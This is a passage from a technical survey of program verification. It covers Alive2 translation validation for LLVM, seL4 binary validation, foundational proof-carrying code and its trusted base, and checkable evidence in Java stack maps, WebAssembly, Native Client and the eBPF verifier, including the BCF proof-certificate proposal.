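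Larger functions need more machinery. Where two paths join, Alive2 merges their values into one if-then-else expression. It represents memory as an array of bytes, and a pointer as a block number with an offset into the block. Uninitialised memory contains *undef*, an unspecified value that may differ each time the program reads it, so x + x can be odd if x is undef. The solver must then handle choices as well as inputs, and the condition becomes:

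for all inputs and outputs, (∃ choices with which the target produces the output) ⇒ (∃ choices with which the source allows it)

Formulas that mix "for all" and "there exists" are hard for solvers, and in some cases Z3 gave up on them.

Alive2 handles a loop by copying its body a fixed number of times and ignoring any input that would need more passes, rather than by looking for a simulation relation. With eight copies, it would compare the two versions of the array sum for arrays of up to about eight elements and would miss an error that appeared only on longer ones. The number of copies needed depends on the optimisation. If a compiler packs 32 passes of the source loop into one pass of the target, Alive2 needs at least 64 copies of the source loop's body to cover two passes of the target.

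The designers chose this limit to avoid false alarms. Alive2 treats the result of an unsupported feature as unknown and gives no verdict on a supposed bug that depends on it. Necula's validator rejected whatever it could not verify, whereas Alive2 lets some wrong compilations through so that nearly every bug it reports is real. For loops, Alive2 is therefore not sound in the sense that a code consumer needs, and its success message, "Transformation seems to be correct!", is suitably cautious.

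### What Alive2 found

Lopes and colleagues first ran Alive2 on LLVM's unit tests, about 36,000 of which exercise IR optimisations. These tests normally pass, but a typical one checks only that the output contains some expected text, such as a shift instruction in place of a division, whereas Alive2 compares the function's meaning before and after optimisation. It detected 121 violations. Fifteen came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests meant to fail, and the largest group, 43, involved undef. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 bugs, 28 of which had fixes by publication.

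One bug involved a sum of four 8-bit integers, a + b + c + d, with the no-overflow flag on every addition. LLVM rewrote it to compute a + c and b + d in one vector instruction and then add the two results, keeping the flags. With a and c equal to 100 and b and d equal to −100, the source computes 0, 100 and then 0, without overflow. The target computes a + c = 200, which does not fit in eight bits, so the result is poison. The fix was to drop the flag from the new additions, because the final answer is still 0 if they wrap around.

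Some violations came from disagreement about what the IR means. The reference document was vague on how poison affects *select*, an instruction that picks one of two values. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible readings. Different parts of the compiler used several of them, which had led to miscompiled programs. A validator needs one exact definition, so they had to get LLVM's developers to agree on one. Their work led to eight changes to the document.

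They also compiled five applications at a high optimisation level and checked every function that an optimisation had changed, limiting each solver call to one minute. To save time, they sometimes checked several passes together.

| Program | Changed functions (approx.) | Passed | Failed | Out of time or memory | Unsupported features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bzip2 | 2,200 | 333 | 10 | 735 | 1,125 |
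| gzip | 2,600 | 884 | 4 | 965 | 754 |
| oggenc | 1,800 | 440 | 4 | 660 | 663 |
| ph7 | 5,600 | 1,393 | 28 | 1,372 | 2,755 |
| SQLite | 12,200 | 2,314 | 38 | 2,202 | 7,543 |

About a fifth of the changed functions passed, and just over half used features that Alive2 did not support. Most of the 84 failures occurred because LLVM replaced "if x then y, otherwise false" with "x and y", which is wrong when x is false and y is poison. The table is good evidence that Alive2 finds real bugs, but weak evidence that LLVM compiled these programs correctly. In a separate test, Alive2 caught 29 of 36 known bugs. Of the seven it missed, one appeared only after about 2<sup>16</sup> loop iterations, and five involved function calls that modify local variables, an effect its memory model ignored.

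Compiler developers adopted Alive2. Lopes, Lee and colleagues reported in a 2021 talk that more than 100 LLVM patches had used it. Anyone can run it on a public website. LLVM's *InstCombine contributor guide*, adopted in March 2024, lists Alive2 proofs among its expectations for contributors to InstCombine, the pass that makes many of LLVM's small local rewrites. Alive2 still checks one function at a time, and according to its documentation, it can report spurious counterexamples on passes that work across functions. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, by Berger, Briles and colleagues, extends the method to the stage that translates IR into 64-bit ARM code.

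### Rewrites from a language model

Alive2's check doesn't depend on a compiler having produced the target, so a language model could write it instead. The model would take a function in IR and propose a shorter or faster version, which Alive2 would accept or reject. A bad proposal would waste only computing time, and the model could use the input in Alive2's counterexample to correct its next attempt.

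Alive2's gaps matter more when a model generates the rewrites than in compiler testing. A compiler developer usually has a reason to believe a rewrite is correct, but a model's rewrite may have no such reasoning behind it. A system that generates candidates until one passes will also accept wrong rewrites that the validator cannot detect. For example, with loops unrolled to a depth of 64, Alive2 would miss an error that appears only on the hundredth iteration. Short, loop-free code is safer because the unrolling bound doesn't apply and the solver is more likely to finish.

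Checking a rewrite on 32-bit integers does not show that it is correct for 8-bit integers or with a different constant, so one accepted rewrite is not yet a general rule for a compiler. Alive, the predecessor of Alive2, had a notation for rules that leave the width open, and Alive2 still supports it. If a model proposed general rules in that notation, they would be much more useful to a compiler than a long list of single cases.

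### Validators with proofs of their own

Alive2 is about 23,000 lines of C++, and it relies on Z3, in which its developers found six soundness bugs along the way. That is acceptable for a tool that looks for bugs, but a compiler that promises correct output needs a better guarantee. CompCert, Leroy's verified C compiler, gets one for some of its optimisations from a validator that is itself proved correct. The theorem has this form:

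for all S and T, if validate(S, T) accepts, then T refines S

In CompCert's register allocation, for example, the proof only has to show that any assignment the validator accepts preserves the program's behaviour. It doesn't depend on the heuristic that chose the registers, so developers can replace the heuristic without changing the proof. Lopes and colleagues mention validators for other single optimisations, such as software pipelining, which overlaps successive passes of a loop. Some of these validators also have proofs, which the researchers say are harder to obtain for general-purpose validators.

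When an optimisation has a direct proof, the compiler does no checking at run time and never discards its own correct output. A proved validator never accepts a wrong optimisation, but it can reject a correct one. In practice, these false alarms come less from undecidability than from ordinary causes, such as a missing algebraic rule or a loop that the validator cannot match to the original. After a false alarm, the compiler can keep the version from before the optimisation, which is correct but slower.

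The evidence for proved compilers is strong. Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, cite a study by Yang and others that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. Five were in CompCert, all in its front end, which had no proof. Yang's group devoted significant resources to testing CompCert's code generation but found no defects in it.

### The compiled seL4 kernel

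Sewell and colleagues nevertheless decided against using CompCert for the seL4 kernel, whose Isabelle proof covered the C code but not the machine code. CompCert's proof uses a different proof assistant and its own formal interpretation of C, which might differ from the one in the seL4 proof, especially where kernel code deliberately breaks the C standard to control the hardware. Spinale (2025) adds in *A Deep Dive into seL4’s Binary Verification Story* that the code CompCert generates is slower than GCC's.

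In 2013, researchers validated GCC's output for about 9,500 lines of C, which compiled to 11,736 machine instructions. They translated both the C and the machine code into the same simple language of control-flow graphs. For the C, they started from the exact formal model used in the existing proof, so it didn't matter whether that model agreed with the C standard, as long as the binary matched it. For the machine code, a decompiler turned the instructions into mathematical functions and proved each one faithful to a detailed model of the ARM instruction set, which had been tested extensively against real processors. Two SMT solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, then compared the graphs one function at a time.

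The C graph has a special error node. Every operation that C restricts, such as a signed addition or a read through a pointer, comes with a test that leads to this node if the operation would be undefined. The comparison assumes, as compilers do, that the C program never reaches this node. For most software this assumption is unproved, but for seL4 the earlier proof had already shown that these errors cannot happen.

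If a loop has a small fixed number of iterations, the tool unrolls it completely. For other loops, it finds a relation between the two versions and proves it by induction, as in the array example. Spinale explains that the search for relations and loop bounds is untrusted. A separate phase checks its results, much as a proof checker does in proof-carrying code.

Sewell and colleagues validated every seL4 function covered by the earlier proof at GCC's first optimisation level. At the second level, which seL4 normally uses, validation succeeded for the vast majority of functions without loops. System calls were 15 to 20 percent slower at the first level than at the second. Like the earlier proof, the validation excluded the assembly routines and the code that reads and writes hardware registers. They also removed unused bytes between fields in some of seL4's data structures, because the method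 handled those bytes badly.

The result depended on highly optimised SMT solvers. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes an effort to repeat it with the most dependable tools available. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* lists a later version of the method, by Matthew Brecknell, Zoltan Kocsis and others, for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

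Validation leaves compiler developers free to change their compilers, as Pnueli and colleagues had hoped, but whoever maintains the validator has to adapt it to those changes. By September 2025, both seL4 and GCC had changed, and the original tool needed updating for both. Spinale was rebuilding it and had finished the checking phase but not the search.

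## What the consumer still has to trust

A consumer that checks every proof still has to trust some parts of the system. Necula and Lee's system has five such parts, and an error in any of them could let an unsafe program run.

| Trusted part | Example of a dangerous error |
|---|---|
| Condition generator | It leaves out the requirement that a store's address be writable |
| Proof rules | A rule permits a read from a list without a test that the list is not empty |
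| Proof checker | It accepts a step whose premises do not match the rule |
| Model of the processor | It describes an instruction as changing one register when the real instruction changes two |
| Safety policy | The precondition lets a program write to a word that it should only read |

If programs use a run-time system, such as a garbage collector, the consumer relies on that too.

### A false rule in Special J

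A faulty axiom in the proof rules of Special J, Cedilla's Java compiler, went unnoticed for years. *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure* (League, 2002) describes it as a major security hole.

The error concerned method calls. A call is safe only if the method's address comes from the table of the object passed as the call's argument. Special J's type for that address recorded the class and the method's signature, but not which object the address came from. If two objects x and y both had the declared type Object, the rules accepted a call to x's method with y as the argument.

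In League's example, x belongs to a subclass whose toString method writes into an array, and x stores the array's address in one of its fields. The object y belongs to a different subclass, which stores an integer in the same position. When x's method runs on y, it treats the integer as an address and writes there. A producer could supply a proof of safety for this code, and the checker would accept it.

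Special J presumably always passed the right object, so tests of its output would not have exposed the false rule. The rule mattered only if someone else wrote the machine code, which is the case proof-carrying code is meant to handle.

League's own compiler used an existential type to avoid the problem. This type ties each method to its object, much as typed assembly language ties a closure's code to its record. The checker therefore rejects y, and the types add no work at run time.

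### Safety without a condition generator

Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, proposed that the consumer trust no type rules. Necula and Morrisett had published proofs that their rules were sound, but those proofs had been checked only by hand and might cover only simplified versions of the systems in use. Appel thought a machine-checked proof of a full condition generator would be daunting, since Cedilla's had 23,000 lines of C. In foundational proof-carrying code, the consumer's designer defines in logic what each machine instruction does and what "safe" means. The producer proves everything else from a few axioms.

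The proofs use *higher-order logic*, in which "for all" can range over functions and properties as well as numbers. It needs few basic rules because most concepts can be defined within it. Necula's encoding, for instance, has an axiom called andi, which combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B". Appel instead defines "A and B" as the statement that, for every formula C, if A ⇒ (B ⇒ C) then C, which makes andi a theorem. If A and B are proved and A ⇒ (B ⇒ C) is assumed for an arbitrary C, using the rule for "implies" twice gives C.

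Appel describes the state of the processor as a pair (r, m), where r gives the contents of each register, including the program counter, and m gives the contents of each memory address. Every instruction is a relation between the state before it and the state after it. An instruction that loads register i from the address in register j plus c relates (r, m) to (r′, m′) if:

r′(i) = m(r(j) + c) ∧ readable(r(j) + c) ∧ (∀x ≠ i. r′(x) = r(x)) ∧ m′ = m

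The safety policy defines "readable". If a load's address is not readable, the state has no successor, just as the abstract machine of 1996 blocked on a forbidden load. A state is safe if every state reachable from it has a successor. A program is safe if starting it leads to a safe state wherever the consumer loads it in memory.

A separate definition relates instructions to the numbers that encode them, so the theorem is about the exact sequence of integers that the processor will execute. The consumer therefore doesn't have to trust an assembler, as it would with typed assembly language.

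Appel and Felty (1999), in *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, work through a program of two instructions on an imaginary processor. The first, at address 100, loads the word whose address is in r1. The second, at address 101, jumps to the return address in r7. The proof gives an invariant for the whole machine. It states that memory still contains the two instructions and that one of these conditions holds:

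- the program counter is 100, r1 holds a readable address and r7 holds a valid return address;
- the program counter is 101 and r7 holds a valid return address;
- the program counter is at a valid return address.

The proof shows that the invariant holds at the start and that each instruction preserves it. The invariant needs the part about memory because the program is itself a list of numbers in memory, which a store instruction could overwrite. Appel and Felty point out that the same definitions would allow a proof about a program that deliberately modifies itself.

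### A typing rule as a theorem

Proofs for large programs have to be automatic, so they still use types. Under one rule in Necula's system, if a pointer x to a pair has type τ₁ × τ₂ in memory m, then the word at x has type τ₁ and the word at x + 1 has type τ₂. The consumer accepts this rule as an axiom.

Appel and Felty instead define a type as a property of a value and a memory. Any word counts as an integer, so int(m)(v) is always true. The type of pairs is:

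pair(τ₁, τ₂)(m)(v) = readable(v) ∧ readable(v + 1) ∧ τ₁(m)(m(v)) ∧ τ₂(m)(m(v + 1))

Necula's rule now follows directly, because its conclusion is part of the definition. A producer with a different language can define other types and prove other rules without the consumer changing anything. Special J's rule for method calls could not be proved this way, because it is false.

Creating a pair is harder than reading one. Suppose r1 points to an existing pair and the program stores two integers elsewhere to make a new one. Each store produces a new memory, m′, but we only know that r1 points to a pair in the old memory, m. Without further information, we can't rule out that one of the stores overwrote the old pair.

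Appel and Felty solve this by adding the set of allocated addresses to the definition of a type. They require a value to keep its type when the allocated set grows, and when memory changes only outside that set. In their example, register r6 marks the end of the allocated region. If r6 is 300, the program writes a new pair to addresses 300 and 301 and then raises r6 to 302. Both addresses were outside the allocated set when the program wrote to them, so the old pair keeps its type. Each kind of type needs its own proof of these two conditions, though most are short.

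### Recursive types and changing memory

The 1999 method suited functional programs that never overwrite old data. It covered recursive types such as lists, but not a type whose values include functions that take arguments of that same type. ML programs can declare such types, for example a type exp that contains functions from exp to exp.

A definition of lists can start with the empty list, add the lists of one element, then those of two, and so on. Each stage only adds values. With exp, each new value is another argument that every function from exp to exp must handle safely, so some functions that qualified at one stage may not qualify at the next. Object-oriented programs depend on types like exp because a method takes its own object as an argument.

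Appel and David McAllester solved the problem by counting execution steps. They replaced "v has type τ" with "v has type τ to approximation k", which means that v behaves like a member of τ in any program that runs for fewer than k instructions. With ⟨k, v⟩ ∈ τ as the notation for this, the definition of a pair becomes:

⟨k, (v₁, v₂)⟩ ∈ τ₁ × τ₂ if, for every j < k, ⟨j, v₁⟩ ∈ τ₁ and ⟨j, v₂⟩ ∈ τ₂

The definition for functions has the same form. A function belongs to a function type to approximation k if, for every j < k, it behaves as the type requires for j steps on any argument that belongs to the argument type to approximation j. Taking a pair apart or calling a function uses at least one instruction, so the meaning of exp at k depends only on its meaning at smaller numbers, and the definition is not circular. An expression that has its type for every k never gets stuck.

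Mutable fields, which a program can overwrite after creating them, caused a different circularity. To show that a write preserves the types of all other data, the proof must specify which type of value each allocated address may hold. The set of allocated addresses therefore becomes a map from addresses to types. But a type is a property that depends on this map, so each is defined in terms of the other. No ordinary set of types can satisfy both definitions, because a set always has more properties than members, so the set of types would have to be larger than itself.

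Appel wrote that this had his group "stumped for over a year". Their tentative answer in 2001 was to store a number that encodes the type instead of the type itself. He also reported that machine-checking their proofs before submitting papers had saved them some embarrassment in this case. In 2002 Amal Ahmed, Appel and Roberto Virga published a model of mutable references that fits within higher-order logic.

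### How small the trusted base became

Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, built a checker for Sparc machine code and counted every line that a consumer would have to trust. Of the 2,668 lines, 1,865 specified the logic, the processor and safety, and 803 lines of C read and checked the proofs.

Most of the specification describes the processor. 1,005 lines define what the instructions do, and 460 define how they are encoded as numbers. Another 295 lines cover logic and arithmetic, and 105 define safety. More than half of the C code is a parser for the specification. Without the parser, a reader would have had to inspect the same definitions as 22,270 table entries.

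The LF tools normally let an author omit details that a program can work out, but the consumer would then have to trust that program, which is about 5,000 lines of ML. Having the tools write out the omitted details would have expanded the specification from 1,700 lines to 11,000. To keep the specification readable, Appel and colleagues rewrote it by hand in a fully explicit style, which added only 124 lines.

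For later systems, the available counts are rough. *Coq trusted kernel code size*, a forum question, quotes a presentation that put the Coq kernel at 18,000 lines, with about one critical bug a year. In a Lean community (2025) discussion, Floris van Doorn estimated that the part of Lean that checks proofs has 20,000 lines and that independent checkers have 6,000 to 8,000, though he warned that he was no authority on the matter.

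| System | What the count covers | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Java virtual machines | Translator or checker, and core run-time system | 50,000–200,000 |
| Special J | Condition generator, rules, checker and run-time system | 36,000 |
| Foundational checker for Sparc | Logic, processor, safety definition and checker | 2,668 |
| Coq | Kernel only | about 18,000 |
| Lean | Kernel only | about 20,000 |
| Independent Lean checkers | Checker, including code for displaying proofs | 6,000–8,000 |

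The rows are only loosely comparable. The Sparc policy requires a program to execute only legal instructions and use only a given range of memory, while Special J enforced Java's type rules. A consumer who wanted programs to respect private data would need a longer policy. The counts for Coq and Lean leave out any model of a processor, but these kernels have to handle large libraries of mathematics at a reasonable speed, which the independent Lean checkers can also do.

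Fewer lines should mean fewer errors, though nobody can say how many. Appel and colleagues cite a finding of one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in the first browsers that ran Java. At that rate, Special J's trusted base would contain about twelve such bugs, and the foundational system's would contain about one. But that rate may not apply to a proof checker.

A small checker allows checks that would be impractical on a large one. An adversary might have tampered with the C compiler that builds the checker, but the compiled checker has only about 3,900 Sparc instructions, so a patient person could compare them with the source. The consumer can also run a proof through a second checker written by someone else. A second checker does not help with errors in the specification, which makes up about two-thirds of the trusted base and had no independent version.

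### What the smaller base cost

By 2001 Appel's group had written about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs, though its treatment of mutable fields was still tentative. These proofs replace rules that a conventional system would state without proof.

They also made the certificates much larger. In 2003 the group tested their checker on a set of lemmas intended for later proofs about Sparc programs. Written out in full, the proof of these lemmas had 287,285 lines. Its compact form was a graph of 4.2 million nodes in which repeated expressions appeared only once. Checking the proof itself took 9.4 seconds on a 1 GHz Pentium III, and that did not include verifying any program. In 1996 the checker for packet filters had finished in under 3 milliseconds on a much slower machine.

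Most of this proof would be the same for every program from a given compiler, so the consumer should need to check it only once. Appel and colleagues planned to have the producer first send the roughly one thousand rules of a low-level typed assembly language, with proofs that they are sound. Each program would then come with only its type annotations, and a simple interpreter would apply the rules that the checker had already confirmed. A preliminary version added 366 lines of C to the trusted base.

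The human effort is easier to justify for a compiler than for a single program. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports that the first complete seL4 proof, in 2009, took 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 7,500 lines of C. That proof establishes far more than memory safety, but it applies to one kernel, whereas Appel's lemmas would apply to any program the compiler could translate.

Schneck and Necula tried a less radical change in *A Gradual Approach to a More Trustworthy, Yet Scalable, Proof-Carrying Code* (2002). They kept the conventional design but sought to remove the proof rules from the trusted base by proving them sound. This would have been enough to catch Special J's error and would let producers supply their own rules.

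### Where the model differs from the machine

A foundational proof is about the processor as the specification describes it. Leaving an instruction out of the specification is harmless, because the definition of safety treats any unknown instruction as illegal, but describing one wrongly is dangerous. Appel and colleagues suggested turning the specification into a simulator and comparing its results with those of a real processor, or comparing the rules for decoding instructions with the output of an existing disassembler.

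Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, sorts the possible gaps into four categories:

- *Policy*: the stated rules are incomplete or wrong, for instance because they let a program treat data as code.
- *Memory model*: the model leaves out something that real memory operations do. Vanegue's example is CompCert's model, which did not support bit fields of variable length.
- *Machine abstraction*: the model simplifies the processor and drops effects that matter. Necula and Lee's model, for example, left out caches, timing and interrupts, so their proofs establish nothing about what a program might reveal through its timing.
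- *Formal system*: the logic does not track how often a program uses a resource, so a program can do extra work without invalidating its proof.

The fourth category is more a limit on the guarantee than a defect. A safety policy restricts what a program may do but does not list everything it does. Vanegue acknowledges that proof-carrying code never aimed to show that a program does only what its specification describes. The other three categories also apply to foundational systems.

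More thorough verification does not remove these gaps. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* describes checkers proved correct down to the machine code. A user must still trust the definitions of the input format and the logic, the processor model and its match with real hardware, and the HOL4 proof assistant. The 2009 proof of seL4 left out 1,200 lines of C start-up code and 600 lines of assembly.

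### The policy as written

Errors in the safety policy are the hardest to detect, because often the policy can be compared only with its designer's intentions. Colby and colleagues describe safety in Cedilla's system as relative to a "user-supplied formal definition of safe behavior". If that definition is incomplete, a harmful program can still have a valid proof.

If the designer of the process-table policy had written wr(r0 ⊕ 8) without requiring a nonzero tag, the flawed program that always writes the data word would have a valid proof. The condition generator, the rules and the checker would all work correctly, and the kernel would run the program. Foundational proof-carrying code would not prevent this. Appel and colleagues warn that the consumer must trust every definition in the statement of the theorem, since a wrong definition leads to a proof of the wrong theorem.

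A policy can also contradict itself. If a precondition required the tag to be both zero and non-zero, a producer could derive any formula from it, and the kernel would accept every program. Appel and Edward Felten's *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* covers how to ensure that a policy is consistent and how to reason about whether the host meets its own obligations under the policy.

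Omissions are harder to find than contradictions because an incomplete policy can still be consistent. The Sparc policy, for example, accepts a program that loops forever, because the program always has a legal next step. A consumer that needs the program to finish has to add that requirement to the policy.

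## Where checkable evidence is used in practice

Java virtual machines, web browsers and the Linux kernel all check outside code before running it, normally without requiring a formal proof. They rely on lighter evidence or their own analysis, and apply the same safety policy to every program of a given kind. SAT solvers do produce complete proofs, though these concern logical formulas rather than programs.

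| System | What the producer supplies | What the consumer checks | Resulting property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java class files | Bytecode and the types of its data at each jump target | Types, in one pass | Type safety |
| WebAssembly | Bytecode with declared types | Types, in one pass | Type safety, and no access to memory outside the module |
| Native Client | Machine code laid out by fixed rules | Layout and permitted instructions | The code stays in its sandbox |
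| Linux eBPF | Bytecode without a proof | Every path through the program | Memory safety and termination |
| SAT solvers | A list of derived clauses | Each derivation | The formula has no solution |

### Stack maps in Java class files

Java bytecode keeps its data in numbered local variables and on an operand stack, but the instructions do not record which types these hold at each point, so the original verifier had to infer them. It followed the types through a method and, where two paths met, merged them into a type that covered both. If a merge changed the types at an instruction it had already examined, it examined that instruction again, repeating the process until nothing changed. Desktop computers had enough memory for this analysis, but smart cards of the 1990s, with a few kilobytes of working memory at most, did not.

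In 1998 Eva Rose and Kristoffer Rose proposed *lightweight bytecode verification*, in which the producer runs the full analysis and ships a certificate containing the types that a single pass could not work out. The smart card then checks each method in one pass. Gerwin Klein and Tobias Nipkow later proved in Isabelle that, given the right certificate, this check accepts the same programs as the full analysis.

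Java 6 brought the idea to ordinary class files in 2006. A compiler now attaches a *stack map* to each method that contains jumps. The map has a frame for every instruction that a jump can reach, giving the types of the local variables and the operand stack at that instruction. For a method that sums an array, the frame at the top of the loop lists an array of integers, two integers for the total and the index, and an empty stack. The format stores each frame as a difference from the one before. The method's signature already gives the type of the array, so this frame adds only two integers and takes five bytes.

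The verifier uses frames as typed assembly language uses typed labels, so it goes through the loop only once, and it rejects the code if a frame is false. Since a frame records only that the index is an integer, the virtual machine still has to compare the index with the array's length, unless its translator can show that the test is redundant. The translator remains in the trusted computing base, as Appel and Wang pointed out.

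Java 6 could fall back on the old verifier when a check with stack maps failed. Java 7 dropped the fallback for new class files, so every tool that rewrote bytecode had to supply correct stack maps, and libraries for editing bytecode were updated to compute them. Virtual machines kept the old verifier for older class files.

### WebAssembly and Native Client

WebAssembly, a portable code format that the major browsers have supported since 2017, needs fewer annotations because its designers restricted the code itself. A branch can go only to the start of an enclosing loop or the end of an enclosing block. Each block declares the types it takes from the operand stack and the types it leaves there, and a local variable keeps one type throughout its function. These declarations determine the types wherever two paths meet, so a browser can validate a module in one pass while the module is still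 downloading. In 2018 Conrad Watt formalised the specification in Isabelle and proved the type system sound, after finding errors in the draft that its designers then corrected.

A valid WebAssembly module cannot jump to an arbitrary address or pass a function arguments of the wrong types. At run time, the browser confines the module's loads and stores to its own region of memory. There is little protection inside that region, so a C program compiled to WebAssembly can still overflow one of its arrays and overwrite the next. A bug in the browser's compiler can also break the sandbox, so in 2021 researchers published VeriWasm, which checks that the compiled machine code stays inside it.

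Google's Native Client applied software fault isolation to machine code inside the Chrome browser. The main difficulty on x86 processors is that instructions vary in length, so a jump into the middle of one can execute instructions that a disassembler did not decode. Native Client's rules divide the code into 32-byte blocks, and no instruction may cross from one block into the next. Before a jump to a computed address, the code must clear the address's low five bits, so the jump always lands at the start of a block. The validator can decode the program from beginning to end and reject any forbidden instruction, because the processor will execute the same instructions that the validator decoded. On 32-bit processors, the hardware's memory segments confined loads and stores.

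In Google's Native Client, the producer's compiler did the harder work of arranging the code so that a validator could check it. The first published validator had fewer than 600 statements of C. In 2012 Greg Morrisett and others built RockSalt, a smaller and faster validator that they proved correct in Coq against a model of x86. Google announced in 2017 that WebAssembly would replace Native Client.

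### The eBPF verifier

Linux lets programs extend the kernel through eBPF, a descendant of the packet filter that Necula and Lee used for comparison in 1996. Its uses now include networking, tracing and security monitoring. A user program submits bytecode, without a proof, through a system call. A verifier inside the kernel analyses the bytecode, and the kernel compiles accepted programs to machine code.

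The BPF verifier follows every path through a program. For each register, it records the range of possible values and any bits whose value is certain. It rejects a program unless it can establish that the program stops. It also processes at most one million instructions for any program (Alden, 2025, *Taking BPF programs beyond one-million instructions*).

This analysis ignores most relations between registers, so it rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that stores two records of function calls, one after the other, in an 800-byte buffer. The first call writes u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and may write at most 800 − u bytes, so it can never pass the end. The verifier tracks the starting position and the length separately, each as a number from 0 to 800. It adds the two maximums, gets 1,600,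 and rejects the program.

Developers then have to rewrite correct code until the verifier accepts it, and the error messages give limited help. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 235 rejections and observed that a message reports where verification stopped, which may be far from the point in the program where a fact the verifier needed was lost.

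The verifier has also accepted unsafe programs. In *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023), Jia, Sahu and colleagues searched the kernel's change records for 2021 and 2022 and confirmed each security-related fix by hand. They counted fixes in the verifier and in *helper functions*, the ordinary kernel functions that eBPF programs may call.

| Kind of error | Verifier | Helper functions | Total |
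|---|---|---|---|
| Access out of bounds | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Null-pointer dereference | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Leak of a kernel pointer | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Arbitrary read or write | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Other | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| All | 22 | 18 | 40 |

One bug, CVE-2022-23222, was a missing check on pointer values that let unprivileged users do forbidden pointer arithmetic, read and write arbitrary kernel memory, and take over the machine. The counts don't give an error rate, and not every bug makes the verifier accept unsafe code. In one, for example, the verifier itself used memory that the kernel had already freed. Still, 22 fixes in two years is a poor record for the component that the guarantee depends on.

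According to Jia and colleagues, kernel developers have become cautious enough to reject uses of eBPF that would let unprivileged users load programs. In practice, Linux therefore relies on who loads a program as well as on the analysis.

*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes the soundness of the whole verifier as an open research problem, made harder by changes in every kernel release. Researchers have addressed parts of it. Agni, for example, translates the verifier's range analysis into logical formulas and checks them with a solver, and kernel developers now run it as part of their routine tests. LWN reported in 2025 that changes to the verifier often matter for security, but that the maintainers of long-lived stable kernels cannot backport every fix.

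### Helper functions

Jia and colleagues argue that even a perfect verifier would leave a large gap, because it checks the program but not the helpers that the program calls. Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, and developers were adding roughly 50 every two years, often to do things the verifier would not let programs do themselves. Some helpers are tiny, but about a third call 500 or more other kernel functions, and one, bpf_sys_bpf, can reach 4,845.

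Researchers wrote two programs that the eBPF verifier accepted, although one crashed the kernel and the other stalled parts of it, both of which the verifier is supposed to prevent. The first program passed the helper bpf_sys_bpf a structure containing a null pointer. The verifier does not inspect arguments that deeply, so the helper followed the pointer and crashed the kernel. The same flaw also allowed reads of arbitrary kernel memory. The second program nested calls to a helper that runs loops. They let it run for 800 seconds, long enough to stall other parts of the kernel, and calculated that deeper nesting would keep a program running for millions of years.

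Their examples support the narrower conclusion that a proof about a program depends on the code it calls. Proof-carrying code and Verve's typed kernel have the same dependence. Analysing the bytecode still helps, because without it a program could crash the kernel even if every helper were correct. Jia and colleagues nevertheless proposed dropping the verifier. Programmers would write extensions in the safe part of Rust, a trusted compiler would check and sign them, and run-time mechanisms such as timers would stop programs that run too long. Jia and colleagues later built such a system, Rex. It avoids the verifier's errors but is open to errors in the Rust compiler and in its own interface to the kernel.

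### A proof on request

The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which Hao Sun and Zhendong Su published in 2025, keeps the verifier and asks for a proof only where the verifier gets stuck. In November 2025 Sun, in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, submitted the first 17 patches to the kernel's developers. When a check fails, the process has five steps:

1. The verifier traces back through the instructions that produced the value in question.
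2. It goes forward again and records each result as an exact expression, without approximation.
3. It forms the condition "the program takes this path and the check fails" and sends it to user space.
4. There an SMT solver, cvc5, shows that no values satisfy the condition, and returns a proof.
5. The kernel checks the proof and resumes its analysis with the new fact.

As in the 1996 system, the kernel computes the formula itself. For the 800-byte buffer, let o be the position where the second write starts, as the kernel computes it, and let t = o + (800 − u) be the position where it ends. The condition includes t > 800. The proof has 33 steps and its certificate takes 852 bytes:

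| Steps | What they establish |
|---|---|
| 0 | 800 < 800 is false |
| 1–2 | u + (800 + −u) = 800, and 800 − u = 800 + −u |
| 3–22 | o = u |
| 23–24 | t = 800 |
| 25–29 | t > 800 is false |
| 30–31 | if the condition holds, t > 800 |
| 32 | contradiction |

Most of the proof concerns the width of numbers. The kernel widens u to 64 bits, adds it to an offset of zero and takes the lower 32 bits. The proof needs 20 steps to show that the result is still u.

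Proofs can be much longer than the argument a person would give. In one of Sun's examples, the program shifts a 32-bit number right by 31 places, which copies its sign bit into every position and leaves either 0 or −1. A bitwise AND with −134 then gives 0 or −134. One test rules out 0, and the next checks whether the value is −136. It never is, so the code behind that test never runs. But −136 differs from −134 in only one bit, which is 0 instead of 1, and the verifier treats each uncertain bit separately. It therefore can't rule out −136, so it analyses the unreachable code, finds an illegal read there and rejects the program. The solver's proof that the branch is unreachable takes 715 steps and 17,244 bytes.

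The checker has 50 rules and about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 for a solver. Sun reported proofs ranging from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took just under three seconds to check. But when Cai and colleagues timed BCF's checker inside the kernel, 98.6 percent of the certificates took about 12 or 13 microseconds each.

With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 (79 percent) of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The programs come from real projects, but Sun obtained the rejections by compiling the same sources with different compilers and settings, then removed files that led the verifier through the same analysis. The figure is therefore good evidence that the method handles compiler-generated code, but weaker evidence about the rejections developers meet while writing new programs.

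### The maintainers' response

Starovoitov (2025), one of eBPF's maintainers, replied to the patches eight days later, noting that his reply was not yet a review. He asked why the repository held about 1,500 files when the paper mentioned 512. He had tried to sort the failures and found many of them similar. Since the paper described only three patterns, he also asked what other gaps the verifier had. The answer matters because fixing a few gaps one by one in the verifier might take less work than adding a new checker.

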